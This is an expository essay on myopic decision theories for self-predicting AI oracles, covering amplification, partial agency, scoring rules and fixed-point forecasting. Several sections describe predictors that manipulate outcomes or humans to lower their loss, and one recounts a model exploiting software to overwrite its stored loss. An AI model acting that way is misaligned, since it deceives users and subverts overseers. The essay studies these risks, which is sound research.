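# Myopic and causally restricted decision theories for models that predict themselves

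## How a model comes to predict itself

A myopic or causally restricted decision theory is a rule for making choices that ignores some of the effects of those choices. AI safety researchers have worked on such rules mostly for predictors, or oracles, which are systems that only output predictions or answers. People may act on these outputs, so a predictor can influence events even though it seems safer than a system that moves money or runs machinery. For example, a forecast of a bank run can start one. If training rewards a predictor for accuracy, it may end up steering events toward its forecasts as well as foreseeing them. The restricted rules are attempts to prevent this steering while preserving the system's ability to predict. Some ignore an answer's effect on the event it describes, others ignore its effect on later questions, and one ignores its effect on anyone's decisions.

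The problem gets worse when a model has to predict something it partly causes. This happens whenever users consult a predictor about their own plans, and one family of training methods creates this situation deliberately.

### Imitating a human who has help

The cleanest version is an idealised process that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A human gets a question and, before answering, may ask a machine subquestions. The machine answers exactly as the same human would if they could also consult the machine. The human is in effect consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the result as an enormous tree of people. The hope is that the tree could answer questions far beyond any one person's ability while relying only on human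 judgement.

Nobody can run an endless tree, so the practical proposals train a model to approximate it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, gave the basic recipe, which they call iterated amplification:

1. A human H receives a question Q and thinks of a subquestion that would help.
2. The model X, in its current state of training, answers the subquestion.
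3. H repeats this a fixed number of times, then writes a final answer A to the original question.
4. X learns, by ordinary supervised learning, to produce A directly when it sees Q.

The human and the helping model together form an amplified overseer. At the start, X answers at random, so the human has to answer without useful help. Once X has learned to answer easy questions, the human can use those answers to tackle slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer too. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for the answers of a human with access to a model M. With unlimited data, model size and training time, imitation would end at a model for which M = Amp(M), which gives the same answers as HCH.

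Christiano and colleagues tried the recipe on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 vertices, with a hand-written algorithm standing in for the human. The model learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on the true answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm per task, while ordinary training took tens of millions of labelled examples. So a model can learn stably from labels it helped to make, at least where questions split neatly into parts. The researchers point out that the experiments don't show whether real people can split up real questions that way.

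Self-reference enters at step 2. The human writes the label A after reading X's subanswers, so a model that learns to predict A is partly learning to predict the consequences of its own answers. To save human labour, Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate the human's part, and they had to keep updating it because the human responds differently as X's subanswers change. They also note that the training questions must cover the subquestions people will ask along the way. The same model is therefore scored separately on the subquestion and on the question that its subanswer helps answer.

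Later systems contain similar loops, though they aren't strictly predictors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two copies of a model that point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge, whose verdict is then used to train the model. *AudioRSI* (2026) uses a copy of the model as the judge instead of a human. The copy compares the model's candidate lines of reasoning about audio in pairs, and the reward combines each candidate's average result with a check on its final answer.

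### Live and frozen copies

A lot depends on which copy of the model does the helping.

When the human consults a live copy, meaning the model as it stands now, a change in how the model answers a subquestion changes what the human reads and may lead the human to write a different label for the main question. Using a frozen copy removes this path from the current model's answer to the label, because the human instead reads the answer of a snapshot that the developers saved earlier.

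Using a fixed snapshot as the human's helper keeps the model in training from influencing its own labels only until the developers replace the snapshot. They will want to replace it, since a helper that never improves leaves the human no better equipped than after the first round. The new snapshot then brings whatever habits training has instilled in the meantime to the human, and those habits shape the next batch of labels. So refreshing the snapshot from time to time mostly just delays the model's influence.

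Christiano and colleagues used something in between. They generated labels using an average of the model's weights over roughly the last thousand training batches, because early experiments suggested that this made training more stable. They compared the averaged model to the "target network" in Q-learning, a lagging copy that supplies the targets a reinforcement learner trains on. Such an average is a weak barrier to influence, since every change to the live model eventually affects it.

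Freezing also does nothing about readers outside the training loop. If the public acts on a forecast before anyone records the outcome, the forecast can change that outcome regardless of which snapshot helped label last month's data. And a snapshot from last week will often reason much like the current model, so the current model's answer remains a good clue to the snapshot's.

A system from November 2026 is near the frozen end. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" role to the language model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer answers questions about what the assistant, which runs on the same weights, will do or has done. Its labels come from responses that the developers sampled from the assistant before the new training began. In one task, the observer estimates the probability that the assistant will show some behaviour after an edit to the prompt, and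 its reward depends on how close this estimate is to the frequency in the samples. The assistant never sees the observer's questions or answers, so reading them can't influence its behaviour.

One path of influence remains, because the observer and the assistant share weights and training the observer also changes the assistant. To limit this, the developers repeatedly train the assistant toward the original model's outputs, partly out of concern that the observer would otherwise learn to describe an assistant that no longer exists. The assistant still changed somewhat, since other monitoring methods worked better on it, on average, after training than before. This change was welcome, but it could not have raised the observer's score, because the labels came from the original assistant. If the labels had come from the assistant as it changed during training, a shift toward more predictable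 behaviour would have raised the score.

### Three channels

A prediction can be connected to the world through the outcome it predicts, through other questions, and through copies of the predictor. The proposals treat these connections differently.

The outcome channel, in which a prediction affects the event it predicts, is the familiar one. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that "somehow brings about its own truth". Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, give the case of a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it forecasts a rise, people buy and prices rise, and a forecast of a fall would likewise come true because people would sell. Accuracy alone therefore can't settle which forecast the oracle gives. They also describe a prediction market on whether a named person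 will find a romantic partner, where a low price may itself put candidates off. Their larger worry is that, because life is chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which people are dead or under something else's control. That worry concerns very capable systems with a great deal of influence, whereas the stock market case can arise whenever people act on the forecast, even if the oracle isn't very capable and has no intention to mislead.

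In the cross-question channel, an answer changes what the model has to predict on other questions without affecting its own outcome. Hubinger notes in passing that a model trained by amplification might simplify its answers, and so make them less useful, if this made the human consulting it easier to predict. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives a similar example, in which a model that imitates a human might give the human a simple plan because someone following a simple plan is easy to imitate. A model with per-question myopia, which chooses each answer only for its score on that question, would have no reason to do either.

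The experiments of Christiano and colleagues show how little the mechanism requires. When the model's subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, the stand-in human returned a question mark. The experimenters left question marks out when they measured whether the model was ready for harder problems, because predicting a question mark is easy and shows no mastery of the task. There is no sign that the model gave muddled subanswers in order to produce question marks. But muddled subanswers did make the stand-in human's answer easier to predict, and a training score that counted question marks would have rewarded them.

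In the copy channel, two copies of one model that face similar questions will probably reach similar answers, so each copy's answer is evidence about the other's even if neither can affect the other. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that a model that knows this about its earlier and later selves might act as if it had made a deal with them. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether to count such correlations. For a predictor, freezing a helper or hiding an answer blocks causal effects but leaves these correlations in place.

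*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story in Abram Demski's essay sequence *Partial Agency* (abramdemski, 2019), illustrates these difficulties. Predict-O-Matic is a machine that predicts almost anything and learns by adjusting itself to reduce its errors. An intern worries that several forecasts might each come true if the machine issued them, so the machine must somehow be choosing among them. A mathematician answers that a system which only nudges its outputs toward what it has observed isn't choosing anything, and might cycle through forecasts without ever settling on one that would come true if issued. An economist eventually compares the machine's insides to a prediction market, where traders earn money by knowing what others don't and can gain such knowledge by causing events themselves. An engineer goes further and argues that the machine might maximise prediction error.

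The characters are each confident, but they can't all be right. Demski has said that he meant the ending partly to convey that none of them was right, and that he is very uncertain himself. Much of their disagreement is about exactly what the machine is optimising and which effects count toward it, which takes a little formalism to state precisely.

### Causal diagrams and scoring rules

A causal diagram is a set of labelled points, called nodes, joined by arrows that show direct effects. In the diagram for a public forecast, one arrow runs from the forecast to the reader's decision, another from that decision to the outcome, and one each from the forecast and the outcome to the score. Nodes that represent an agent's choice are labelled as decision nodes. Here, these are the forecast and the reader's decision.

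Intervening on a node means setting its value by hand, ignoring whatever would normally have determined it, and working out what changes downstream. This differs from observing the value. A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm, but pushing its needle down doesn't change the weather.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to treat its own choice as an intervention and take the option with the best expected effects. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* illustrates CDT with a simple imitation task. A human chooses between two actions, with probability 1/4 for one and 3/4 for the other, and an agent gets 1 point for matching the human and 0 otherwise. The agent's choice has no causal effect on the human, so CDT compares expected scores of 0.25 and 0.75 and picks the likelier action, as an imitator should. This becomes a problem when the agent's answer can affect the human, because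 CDT then counts that effect as another way to gain points. A CDT agent will use the outcome channel and the cross-question channel wherever they exist, but it will ignore the copy channel, which involves no causal effect of its choice.

Predictions in these problems are usually scored with a proper scoring rule, under which a predictor gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes, provided the prediction does not change the outcome. Two such rules recur, and lower scores are better in both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened.

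The proviso matters, and the Brier score shows why. Suppose an event has chance q and the predictor states p. The expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² measures how wrong the stated probability is. The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is and is largest when q is one half. If q is a fixed fact about the world, the predictor cannot reduce the uncertainty, so its best policy is to state p = q.

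If people hear the forecast and react to it, q depends on p, so changing p changes both terms. A score maximiser chooses the answer with the best expected score, taking into account the answer's effect on the outcome. It can therefore accept some inaccuracy in exchange for an event that is closer to certain, and the same scoring rule no longer makes honesty the best policy.

### Two worked examples

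Two small cases make the proposals easier to compare. Both are invented, and their numbers come from no published work.

Example A isolates the outcome channel. A hospital appeal has to reach its target by the end of the month, and the organisers ask an oracle for the probability that it will. Donors like to join a campaign that is going to succeed. If the oracle announces probability p, the chance of success becomes

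q = 0.2 + 0.5p.

If the oracle announces 0, the appeal has a 20% chance of succeeding. The chance rises to 45% if it announces 0.5 and to 70% if it announces 1. If nobody reads the answer, the chance is 30%, so a low enough forecast is worse for the appeal than no forecast. After the deadline, the oracle's forecast is scored with a proper scoring rule.

Example B isolates the cross-question channel. A human has to choose between two designs for a transit system and asks a model a subquestion about the risks of one of them. The model incurs a log loss on its answer, measured against the answer an amplified overseer would give. The human reads the model's answer and chooses a design, and the model must predict that choice, also under log loss. The model could give an honest answer to the subquestion, which sets out the considerations and leaves the human equally likely to choose either design.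 It could instead give a stock answer that repeats a familiar warning about cost, after which the human nearly always chooses the cheaper design.

| Answer to the subquestion | Loss on the subquestion | The human's choice | Expected loss on the choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.10 | 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Stock | 0.30 | 95% one way | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The losses on the choice are the lowest any predictor could expect. For an even split, the best forecast is 50/50, with an expected loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. For a human who goes one way 95% of the time, the best forecast is 95%, with an expected loss of about 0.20. The stock answer adds 0.20 to the loss on the subquestion but takes 0.49 off the loss on the choice, so its total loss is lower even though it helps the human less.

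This arithmetic assumes that a live copy of the model answers the human's subquestion. If a frozen snapshot answers it instead, the current model's preferred answer doesn't affect the expected loss on the choice, and the stock answer has no advantage until the developers refresh the snapshot.

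## Partial agency and myopia

In Example B, a model that minimises its total loss gives the stock answer, because that answer has a total loss of 0.50 instead of 0.79. Training on those losses wouldn't necessarily produce such a model, though. In the first essay of his *Partial Agency* sequence, Demski argued that ordinary training for prediction tends to miss reductions in loss of this kind. He called the resulting behaviour partial agency, which means optimising through some channels of influence while ignoring others, whereas a full agent would use every channel it had.

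### Three descriptions and a paradox

Demski describes partial agency as stop-gradients, as myopia and as directionality.

A stop-gradient is a device from neural network training, in which a programmer tells the learning algorithm to treat some quantity as a constant even though it depends on the weights that the algorithm is adjusting. Demski finds the same move in game theory. Write u(x, y) for a player's payoff when the player follows strategy x and the others expect strategy y. If the others know the player well, y is the same as x. Yet the standard solution, a Nash equilibrium, is a strategy x* such that

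u(x*, x*) ≥ u(x, x*) for every x.

The player looks for improvements in the first slot and holds the second fixed, although the same strategy fills both.

The game of chicken shows how this can lower an agent's payoff. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can go straight or swerve. Suppose that if only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other wins 1. If both go straight, they crash and each loses 10, and if both swerve, each gets 0. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver goes straight 10% of the time and expects to lose 0.1. But if opponents learn a driver's habits and respond to them, the driver does better by always going straight, because the opponents will then always swerve and the driver will win 1 each round. Training that rewards each round separately never credits going straight in one round for making opponents swerve in later rounds. Demski therefore calls this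 myopia, a term taken from Hubinger.

Demski's term "directionality" describes a learner that reduces disagreement between its beliefs and reality only by changing its beliefs, as people normally do. A loss function measures only the size of the disagreement, so changing reality would reduce the loss just as well.

Besides prediction, Demski's examples of partial agency include leaving an off switch alone and refusing to tamper with one's own reward. Causal decision theory also counts as partial, because it ignores the copy channel. Demski admits that the concept is "probably confused", and that it seems odd to call an agent partial merely because it won't tamper.

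The paradox is that partial agency is everywhere in nature but ought not to last. Evolution, for example, favours a gene that lowers other organisms' rate of reproduction as much as one that raises its carriers' own, even when the population as a whole suffers. Yet if using every channel earns a better score, a process that selects for score should eventually find agents that do so. Designing the process to ignore a channel doesn't obviously help, because it then can't penalise agents for using that channel. For this reason Demski had long assumed that all agents tend toward full agency and that attempts to engineer anything less would probably fail. Demski's tentative answer to the paradox is that learning produces partial agency by default, so nobody has to build it into a full optimiser.

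### Why training leaves the saving unclaimed

Suppose a neural network faces Example B many times and learns by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example in the direction that would have reduced the loss on that example. On the subquestion, the honest answer has a loss of 0.10 and the stock answer 0.30, so the adjustment favours the honest answer. On the question about the human's choice, the adjustment strengthens the parts of the network that predicted the choice well, with the subanswer treated as a fixed input. The human's new predictability lowers the loss by 0.49, but the adjustment does not reinforce the part of the network that made the human more predictable.

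Manipulation could still survive by luck, if the same pattern of weights happens to both give the stock answers and forecast the cheaper design. Good forecasts would then strengthen both behaviors. Demski thinks this situation is fragile, because other patterns can make the same forecast without giving the stock answers. He calls them parasites, since they benefit from the manipulation without contributing to it. They also receive part of the credit for the forecast, so the manipulative pattern may gain less credit than it loses by giving stock answers.

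As a rough illustration, if the 0.49 is divided equally among all the patterns that make the forecast, then with one parasite the manipulative pattern gains 0.245, loses 0.20 and barely survives. With two parasites, it gains only 0.16 and shrinks. Real gradients don't divide the gain equally, but additional parasites still weaken the manipulative pattern. Every subquestion also strengthens the patterns that answer honestly. Once those dominate, the human goes back to choosing evenly and the network's total loss rises to 0.79. In this case, the developers want the network to fail to coordinate with itself.

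Reinforcement learning, by contrast, credits earlier actions with later rewards. If the developers added the two losses and delivered the sum as one reward at the end, training would reinforce the stock answer.

The argument has gaps. Demski offered it as rough intuition and asked whether anyone could formalise it. It relies on the network containing parasites, which may be scarce if the network has developed an inner optimiser, meaning a learned component that searches for ways to achieve a goal. All the credit would then go to one coherent structure, and few other patterns would contain enough information to exploit its plans. An inner optimiser could also answer myopically throughout training while having longer-term goals. Finally, the argument describes where training ends up if it runs for long enough. Hubinger replied that far-sighted algorithms may be simpler than partial ones, and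 Demski agreed that manipulators might therefore turn up in practice even if they would lose in the limit.

### Is it just independence?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, offered a simpler explanation in the comments on Demski's essay. Learning algorithms usually assume that their data points are drawn independently from the same source. In supervised learning, a data point is one question with its answer, so the algorithm cannot represent the effect of an answer on the next question. Shah contrasted this with an imaginary algorithm outside the universe that simulates all of history, scores the agent at the end, adjusts it and starts again. That algorithm would produce a full agent. Any real algorithm has to learn from fragments of history and misses some of the links between them.

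This fits Example B well. The two questions there are not independent, and the algorithm selects the honest answer only because it treats them as independent.

Demski at first accepted the explanation but later decided that independence was irrelevant. His counterexample is Solomonoff induction, where the parasites win even though it doesn't assume independence. Solomonoff induction is an idealised predictor that starts with every computable hypothesis about the whole sequence of data and reweights them by how well they have predicted so far.

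The figures in Example B show how. Suppose one hypothesis dominates and gives stock answers, while a minor one would have given honest answers. The human reads the dominant hypothesis's answer and becomes predictable, so both hypotheses lose only 0.20 on the choice. On the subquestion, the dominant hypothesis loses 0.30 and the minor one 0.10. Under log loss, a hypothesis's weight shrinks by a factor of e raised to minus its loss. Each round therefore multiplies the dominant hypothesis's weight relative to the minor one by about 0.82, and after ten rounds it has about 14% of the relative weight it started with. At some point it no longer controls the answer and the manipulation stops, even though the method never identifies which hypothesis was in control when the human became predictable.

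*Defining Myopia*, Demski's follow-up, distinguishes not remembering the past from not looking ahead to the future. A system that predicts a long sequence one item at a time can use everything it has seen and still aim only to get the next item right. Shah answered that he had meant independence only as a particularly clean case. He also doubted the whole approach, because a model that can reason, and is really trying to maximise some simple function of the history of the universe, can work through these same arguments and move toward full agency. Demski's claim is about which models the training process favours, and he limits it to cases where the rules of that process stay intact. It therefore does not cover a model that already has far-sighted goals and the means to change the rules.

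### Tampering with the score

Wei Dai, an independent researcher, pointed out a different problem: supervised learning may give a model no incentive to manipulate future questions, but the model could still manipulate the current one. Suppose training produces an inner optimiser whose goal is a low number in the memory location where the computer stores the loss. For a long time, it pursues that goal by answering a very wide range of questions well. Once it understands its situation well enough, it might output a string that exploits a flaw in the software that processes its answers, take over the machine and overwrite the number. A perfectly myopic model could do this, because it doesn't have to do worse on one question to do better on another.

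Hubinger said he would be very surprised by this. He expects inner optimisers to have goals that are simple to state in terms of their inputs. Evolution gave animals an aversion to pain, which is easy to detect, rather than a concern for spreading their DNA, which takes an elaborate model of the world even to define. A concern for the contents of a memory location seemed to him more like the DNA case. Dai replied that the simpler goals wouldn't score as well if the training data were diverse enough, so enough training and computing power should eventually produce a concern for the stored loss, unless something else went wrong first.

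Another commenter suggested that a model could also drift into such a goal after starting with the right one. A model that aims at accurate answers may later learn that a certain memory location holds the official answers. In its experience, the contents of that location always match the accurate answers. If the model comes to confuse the two concepts, it may end up aiming at the contents of the memory. Continued training would favour this change, because the official answers contain some errors and the memory location matches them exactly, errors included.

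Hubinger and Dai could both be right, because Hubinger's reply is about what training is likely to find first and Dai's is about what the loss eventually favours. Dai's point would still be a problem for a developer who plans to keep training. Demski tentatively agreed with Hubinger about what is likely but conceded the conceptual point to Dai. The three descriptions aren't equivalent. Directionality implies myopia, but a myopic model can still change the world to fit its answer if it does so within a single question.

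### Kinds of myopia

Researchers use "myopia" for several restrictions, which give different answers even in a case as small as Example B. *Defining Myopia* has a notation for some of them. Let w(n, i) be the weight that the nth decision places on the ith reward. Per-question myopia, which the essay calls absolute myopia, sets w to 1 when i = n and to 0 otherwise. Episodic myopia, or myopia per time window, sets w to 1 when the decision and the reward fall in the same episode and to 0 otherwise. Exponential discounting multiplies the weight by a constant c for each step into the future.

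The essay suggests calling weights myopic when decisions made at different times disagree about what matters. Ordinary exponential discounting isn't myopic on this test, however steep it is, because today's decision and tomorrow's agree on how to trade off any two later rewards. Other researchers are less strict. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls an agent "time-limited myopic" if it has a time discount rate of zero, by which it means that later rewards count for nothing. (An economist would use the same phrase for someone who values the future as much as the present.)

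The table applies these rules to Example B, on the assumption that the choice comes one step after the subquestion.

| Rule for choosing the subanswer | Loss counted, honest | Loss counted, stock | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per question | 0.10 | 0.30 | Honest |
| Time window containing both questions | 0.79 | 0.50 | Stock |
| Time window ending between them | 0.10 | 0.30 | Honest |
| No weight on later steps | 0.10 | 0.30 | Honest |
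| Half weight on the next step | 0.45 | 0.40 | Stock |

Per-question myopia solves the problem because 0.10 beats 0.30 whatever happens afterwards. Whether the other rules work depends on the set-up. Time windows work only if no subquestion shares a window with a question it influences, which is hard to guarantee when a human asks several things in one sitting. Discounting fails if the next step gets more than about 41% of full weight. Giving later steps no weight works only if the two questions fall in different steps.

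*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) distinguishes how far ahead a model looks from what its training rewards, and finds that language models like GPT are myopic in neither respect. They take the future into account when they predict text. They are also trained for accuracy over a whole sequence, so training can reinforce a computation at one word for improving predictions of later words. Developers could prevent this by putting stop-gradients in the attention layers, which carry information forward from earlier words. Training still doesn't reward manipulating the training text, because that text doesn't depend on the model's outputs. This independence fails when developers train models on text that AI systems wrote.

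A myopic predictor can also produce far-sighted text. Someone who predicts a chess master's next move will name a move that belongs to a long plan, even though the prediction itself serves no plan. Similarly, a predictor that ignores every consequence of its answer may write what an ambitious, power-seeking person would write, because it is predicting such a person. Readers who act on that answer are acting on the simulated person's plan.

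Myopia also does not determine what a model is trying to do. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about its present reward presses it, but another myopic agent could have the goal of never pressing the button. Any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal, so knowing that a model is myopic is not enough to show that it is safe.

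### Why per-question myopia does nothing for Example A

The hospital appeal in Example A involves a single question, so a myopic oracle has no other questions to ignore. With q = 0.2 + 0.5p, the expected Brier loss simplifies to 0.20 + 0.10p. An oracle that minimizes its loss on this question therefore announces 0, which hurts the appeal and is also inaccurate. *Defining Myopia* acknowledges the general problem that a model can choose strategically among self-fulfilling prophecies and still satisfy per-question myopia, because its current output earns it a high reward now.

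In the discussion beneath that essay, Hubinger suggested a stricter requirement, that the model's objective should concern only its output and not the consequences. Demski objected that anyone can rewrite a goal about the world as a goal about outputs, by giving each output the value of its expected effects. Hubinger agreed and specified that the evaluation mustn't be based on those effects. He thought self-fulfilling prophecies would still be possible but worried less about them, as long as the model wasn't choosing among them with hostile intent. Philosophers had already considered what it means to evaluate a belief without basing the evaluation on its effects.

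### An epistemic bribe

Many philosophers hold that accuracy is the basic good for beliefs and that the rules of rational belief are those that serve it best. In "Epistemic Decision Theory" (2013), Hilary Greaves tested this view with cases in which a belief changes the facts, the best known of which is Imps.

Emily is walking in a garden and can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and may come out in a minute. They can read her mind, and each comes out with chance 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence, or degree of belief, that there is a child in front of her. If Emily believes her eyes, x is 1 and each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. If she somehow convinces herself that nobody is there, x is 0 and all ten are certain to come out, which she can predict perfectly.

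Add up the squared errors on all eleven claims, with Emily's credence about each hidden child equal to the true chance. Her expected total is

(1 − x)² + 10(1 − 0.5x)(0.5x) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x².

Her total penalty is 2.5 if she believes her eyes (x = 1) and 1 if she denies what she sees (x = 0). The penalty rises with x throughout this range, so she scores better the more she deceives herself. As in the transit example, she accepts a loss on one question because it makes others easier.

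The size of the bribe depends on the scoring rule. Under log loss, complete self-deception incurs an infinite penalty, since it means assigning a credence of 0 to something true. But a credence of 0.05 still reduces the expected total penalty from 6.93 to about 4.17. Konek and Levinstein (2019), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, note that for any measure of accuracy, one can construct a case in which the bribe works. *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* is more sceptical of Greaves's original case and questions its assumption about what Emily could do.

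Konek and Levinstein answer Greaves by distinguishing the act of adopting a belief from the state of having it. They borrow an illustration from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man goes shopping with a list and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if the detective then writes down butter, that mistake is in the notes. Acts are like the shopping, and their value lies in making the world match what the agent wants. A belief is like the notes in that it is good to the extent that it matches the world, and having changed the world does not count in its favor.

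To judge a state of belief, one holds the facts fixed and asks whether another state would fit them better. Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. The child is in front of her and the other ten are on their way out. Given these facts, a credence of 1 in all eleven claims would score 0, while her own credences score 1. Konek and Levinstein call her irrational because, by her own lights, another state is more accurate. If she adopted that state, the other children would go back to tossing coins, and her expected score would be 5. That is a reason not to switch, but it doesn't affect which state fits the facts better.

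The reply does show that a predictor can value accuracy without being committed to taking the bribe, because there is a coherent way of valuing accuracy that gives no credit for influence. This restriction is also less arbitrary than it may look. Konek and Levinstein point out that if beliefs earned credit for whatever accuracy they caused, the same reasoning would apply to building a particle collider or reading one's sister's diary, which are practical choices even for someone who cares only about accuracy.

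It also assumes that Emily knows her own credences and the chances that follow from them, and that she trusts those chances over her own opinions. Konek and Levinstein concede that this last rule isn't fully general, since one could devise a case that rewards false beliefs about the chances themselves. The main premise is that fit makes a belief good, and someone who thinks rational belief should promote accuracy by any means will reject it. In *When Propriety Is Improper*, Blackwell and Drucker (2017) also distinguish two projects that others treat as one, but conclude that a norm many of the field's results depend on cannot hold in one of them.

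More importantly for AI, the reply is about which evaluation deserves to be called epistemic, but a developer needs to know which evaluation a trained model will carry out. Konek and Levinstein agree that an agent who cares only about accuracy and can choose what to believe has good practical reason to take the bribe. A model that selects its answers for their effect on its score is such an agent.

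Their test handles Example A, which per-question myopia could not. The only forecast that matches the chance it creates is 0.4, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. In other cases the test does not select a single forecast. Greaves describes Bob, who is about to leap across a chasm and whose chance of success equals his confidence. Every level of confidence passes the test, including complete certainty that he will fall. Konek and Levinstein add the case of Alice, whose insecure boss is sure to promote her if her credence in promotion is below one half and sure not to otherwise, so no credence passes. They accept this result and say the fault lies in the world, but an oracle in that position still has to give a forecast.

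## Stop-gradient predictors and fixed points

Konek and Levinstein's test favours a forecast that matches the chance it creates, but it doesn't explain how a predictor would arrive at one. A predictor could do so using a stop-gradient. It improves its forecast while treating the chance of the event as constant, then updates that chance to reflect the new forecast, and repeats. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) compares this procedure with simply maximising the score. Much of the mathematics first appeared in a blog post by Treutlein and Hudson on yes-or-no forecasts like the one in Example A.

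### Optimal answers and stable answers

Let f(p) be the chance of the event once the predictor has announced p. In Example A, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for announcing p when the chance is q. Scores are negated losses, so higher is better. A proper rule is strictly proper if announcing q is the only way to get the best expected score when the chance is q. The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper.

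A score maximiser announces the p that gives the highest value of

S(p, f(p)).

A stop-gradient predictor instead holds the world still while it compares forecasts, so it has no reason to move away from an answer p* when

S(p*, f(p*)) ≥ S(p, f(p*)) for every p.

Such an answer is stable. The condition has the same form as Demski's inequality for a Nash equilibrium, with p varying in the first slot while the second stays put. (Machine learning researchers call the two kinds of answer "performatively optimal" and "performatively stable".)

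Under a strictly proper rule, the stable answers are exactly the fixed points. The proof is short:

1. Suppose p* is a fixed point, so f(p*) = p*. Then S(p*, f(p*)) = S(p*, p*). Because the rule is proper, this is at least S(p, p*) for every p, and S(p, p*) is the same as S(p, f(p*)). So p* is stable.
2. Suppose p* is stable. Then p* is a best announcement when the chance is f(p*). Because the rule is strictly proper, the only best announcement for that chance is f(p*). So p* = f(p*).

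In Example A the stable answer is therefore 0.4, whereas the score maximiser announces 0. Their Brier losses break down as follows.

| Predictor | Announces | Resulting chance | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score maximiser | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Stop-gradient | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The score maximiser's forecast is inaccurate, since an appeal that it gives no chance succeeds one time in five. The error lowers its expected score by 0.04, but the forecast also makes the outcome easier to predict, which raises the expected score by 0.08.

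A little calculus shows exactly what the stop-gradient removes. The expected Brier loss multiplies out to p² − 2pq + q. When q depends on p, the slope of the loss is

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p),

where f′(p) is the rate at which the chance rises with the forecast. The term 2(p − f(p)) measures what the predictor could gain by moving its forecast toward the current chance. The other term measures what it could gain by moving the chance, and the stop-gradient deletes it. In Example A the two terms are p − 0.4 and 0.5 − p. The accuracy term alone is zero at 0.4. Added together, they come to 0.1 whatever p is, so a lower forecast always means a lower loss and the score maximiser goes all the way down to 0.

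Oesterheld and colleagues derive the same split for differentiable proper scoring rules in general, and it explains why a score maximiser is so rarely accurate. The accuracy term is zero at a fixed point, so a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if the influence term is zero there too. Under the Brier score, that requires either a forecast of exactly one half or an audience that doesn't respond to small changes in the forecast. They proved that, under mild conditions, this coincidence has probability zero if the audience's reaction is a random smooth function. In their simulations of questions with five possible outcomes and random linear reactions, the score maximiser's forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the true distribution.

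### Could a better scoring rule do the job?

Keeping the score maximiser and changing the scoring rule would be simpler. Log loss helps somewhat in Example A because announcing 0 now risks an infinite loss. The score maximiser therefore announces about 0.18, and the appeal then succeeds with probability about 0.29.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the forecast's error arbitrarily small, given a known limit on how strongly the outcome's probability responds to the forecast. But any such rule must penalize the same small error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might forecast badly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every way the probabilities might respond to the forecast within such a limit.

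Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that most of the theory of scoring rules assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated openly in 1956. They studied forecasts conditional on an intermediate variable, which in Example A might be the number of donors. If the forecast affects the outcome only through that number, the chance of success given the number doesn't depend on the forecast, so a correct answer exists. They showed that the classical rules still fail to elicit it, because the forecast can change how many people give, and hence which of the conditional probabilities is scored.

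### Settling on a fixed point

The simplest stop-gradient procedure announces, in each round, the chance that the last announcement produced. If the oracle in Example A starts at 0.9, the chance becomes 0.65, so it announces 0.65 next, then 0.525, then 0.4625. The distance from the fixed point, 0.4, halves each round because the slope of f is 0.5.

In general this procedure converges to a fixed point p* from any nearby start if f is continuously differentiable there and

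|f′(p*)| < 1.

If the absolute value of the slope is everywhere below some constant less than 1, there is exactly one fixed point, and the procedure converges to it from any starting point.

Gradient steps, which move the forecast only part of the way, converge in more cases than full replacement does. Treutlein and Hudson proved that small enough steps converge locally whenever f′(p*) < 1, provided that the penalty for a small error near p* grows with the square of the error, as it does for both rules used here. Suppose the audience is contrarian, so that near a fixed point of 0.5 each extra point on the forecast lowers the chance of the event by two points. Starting at 0.55, full replacement gives 0.4, then 0.7, then 0.1, and never settles. Gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.1 under the Brier score give 0.52 and then 0.508.

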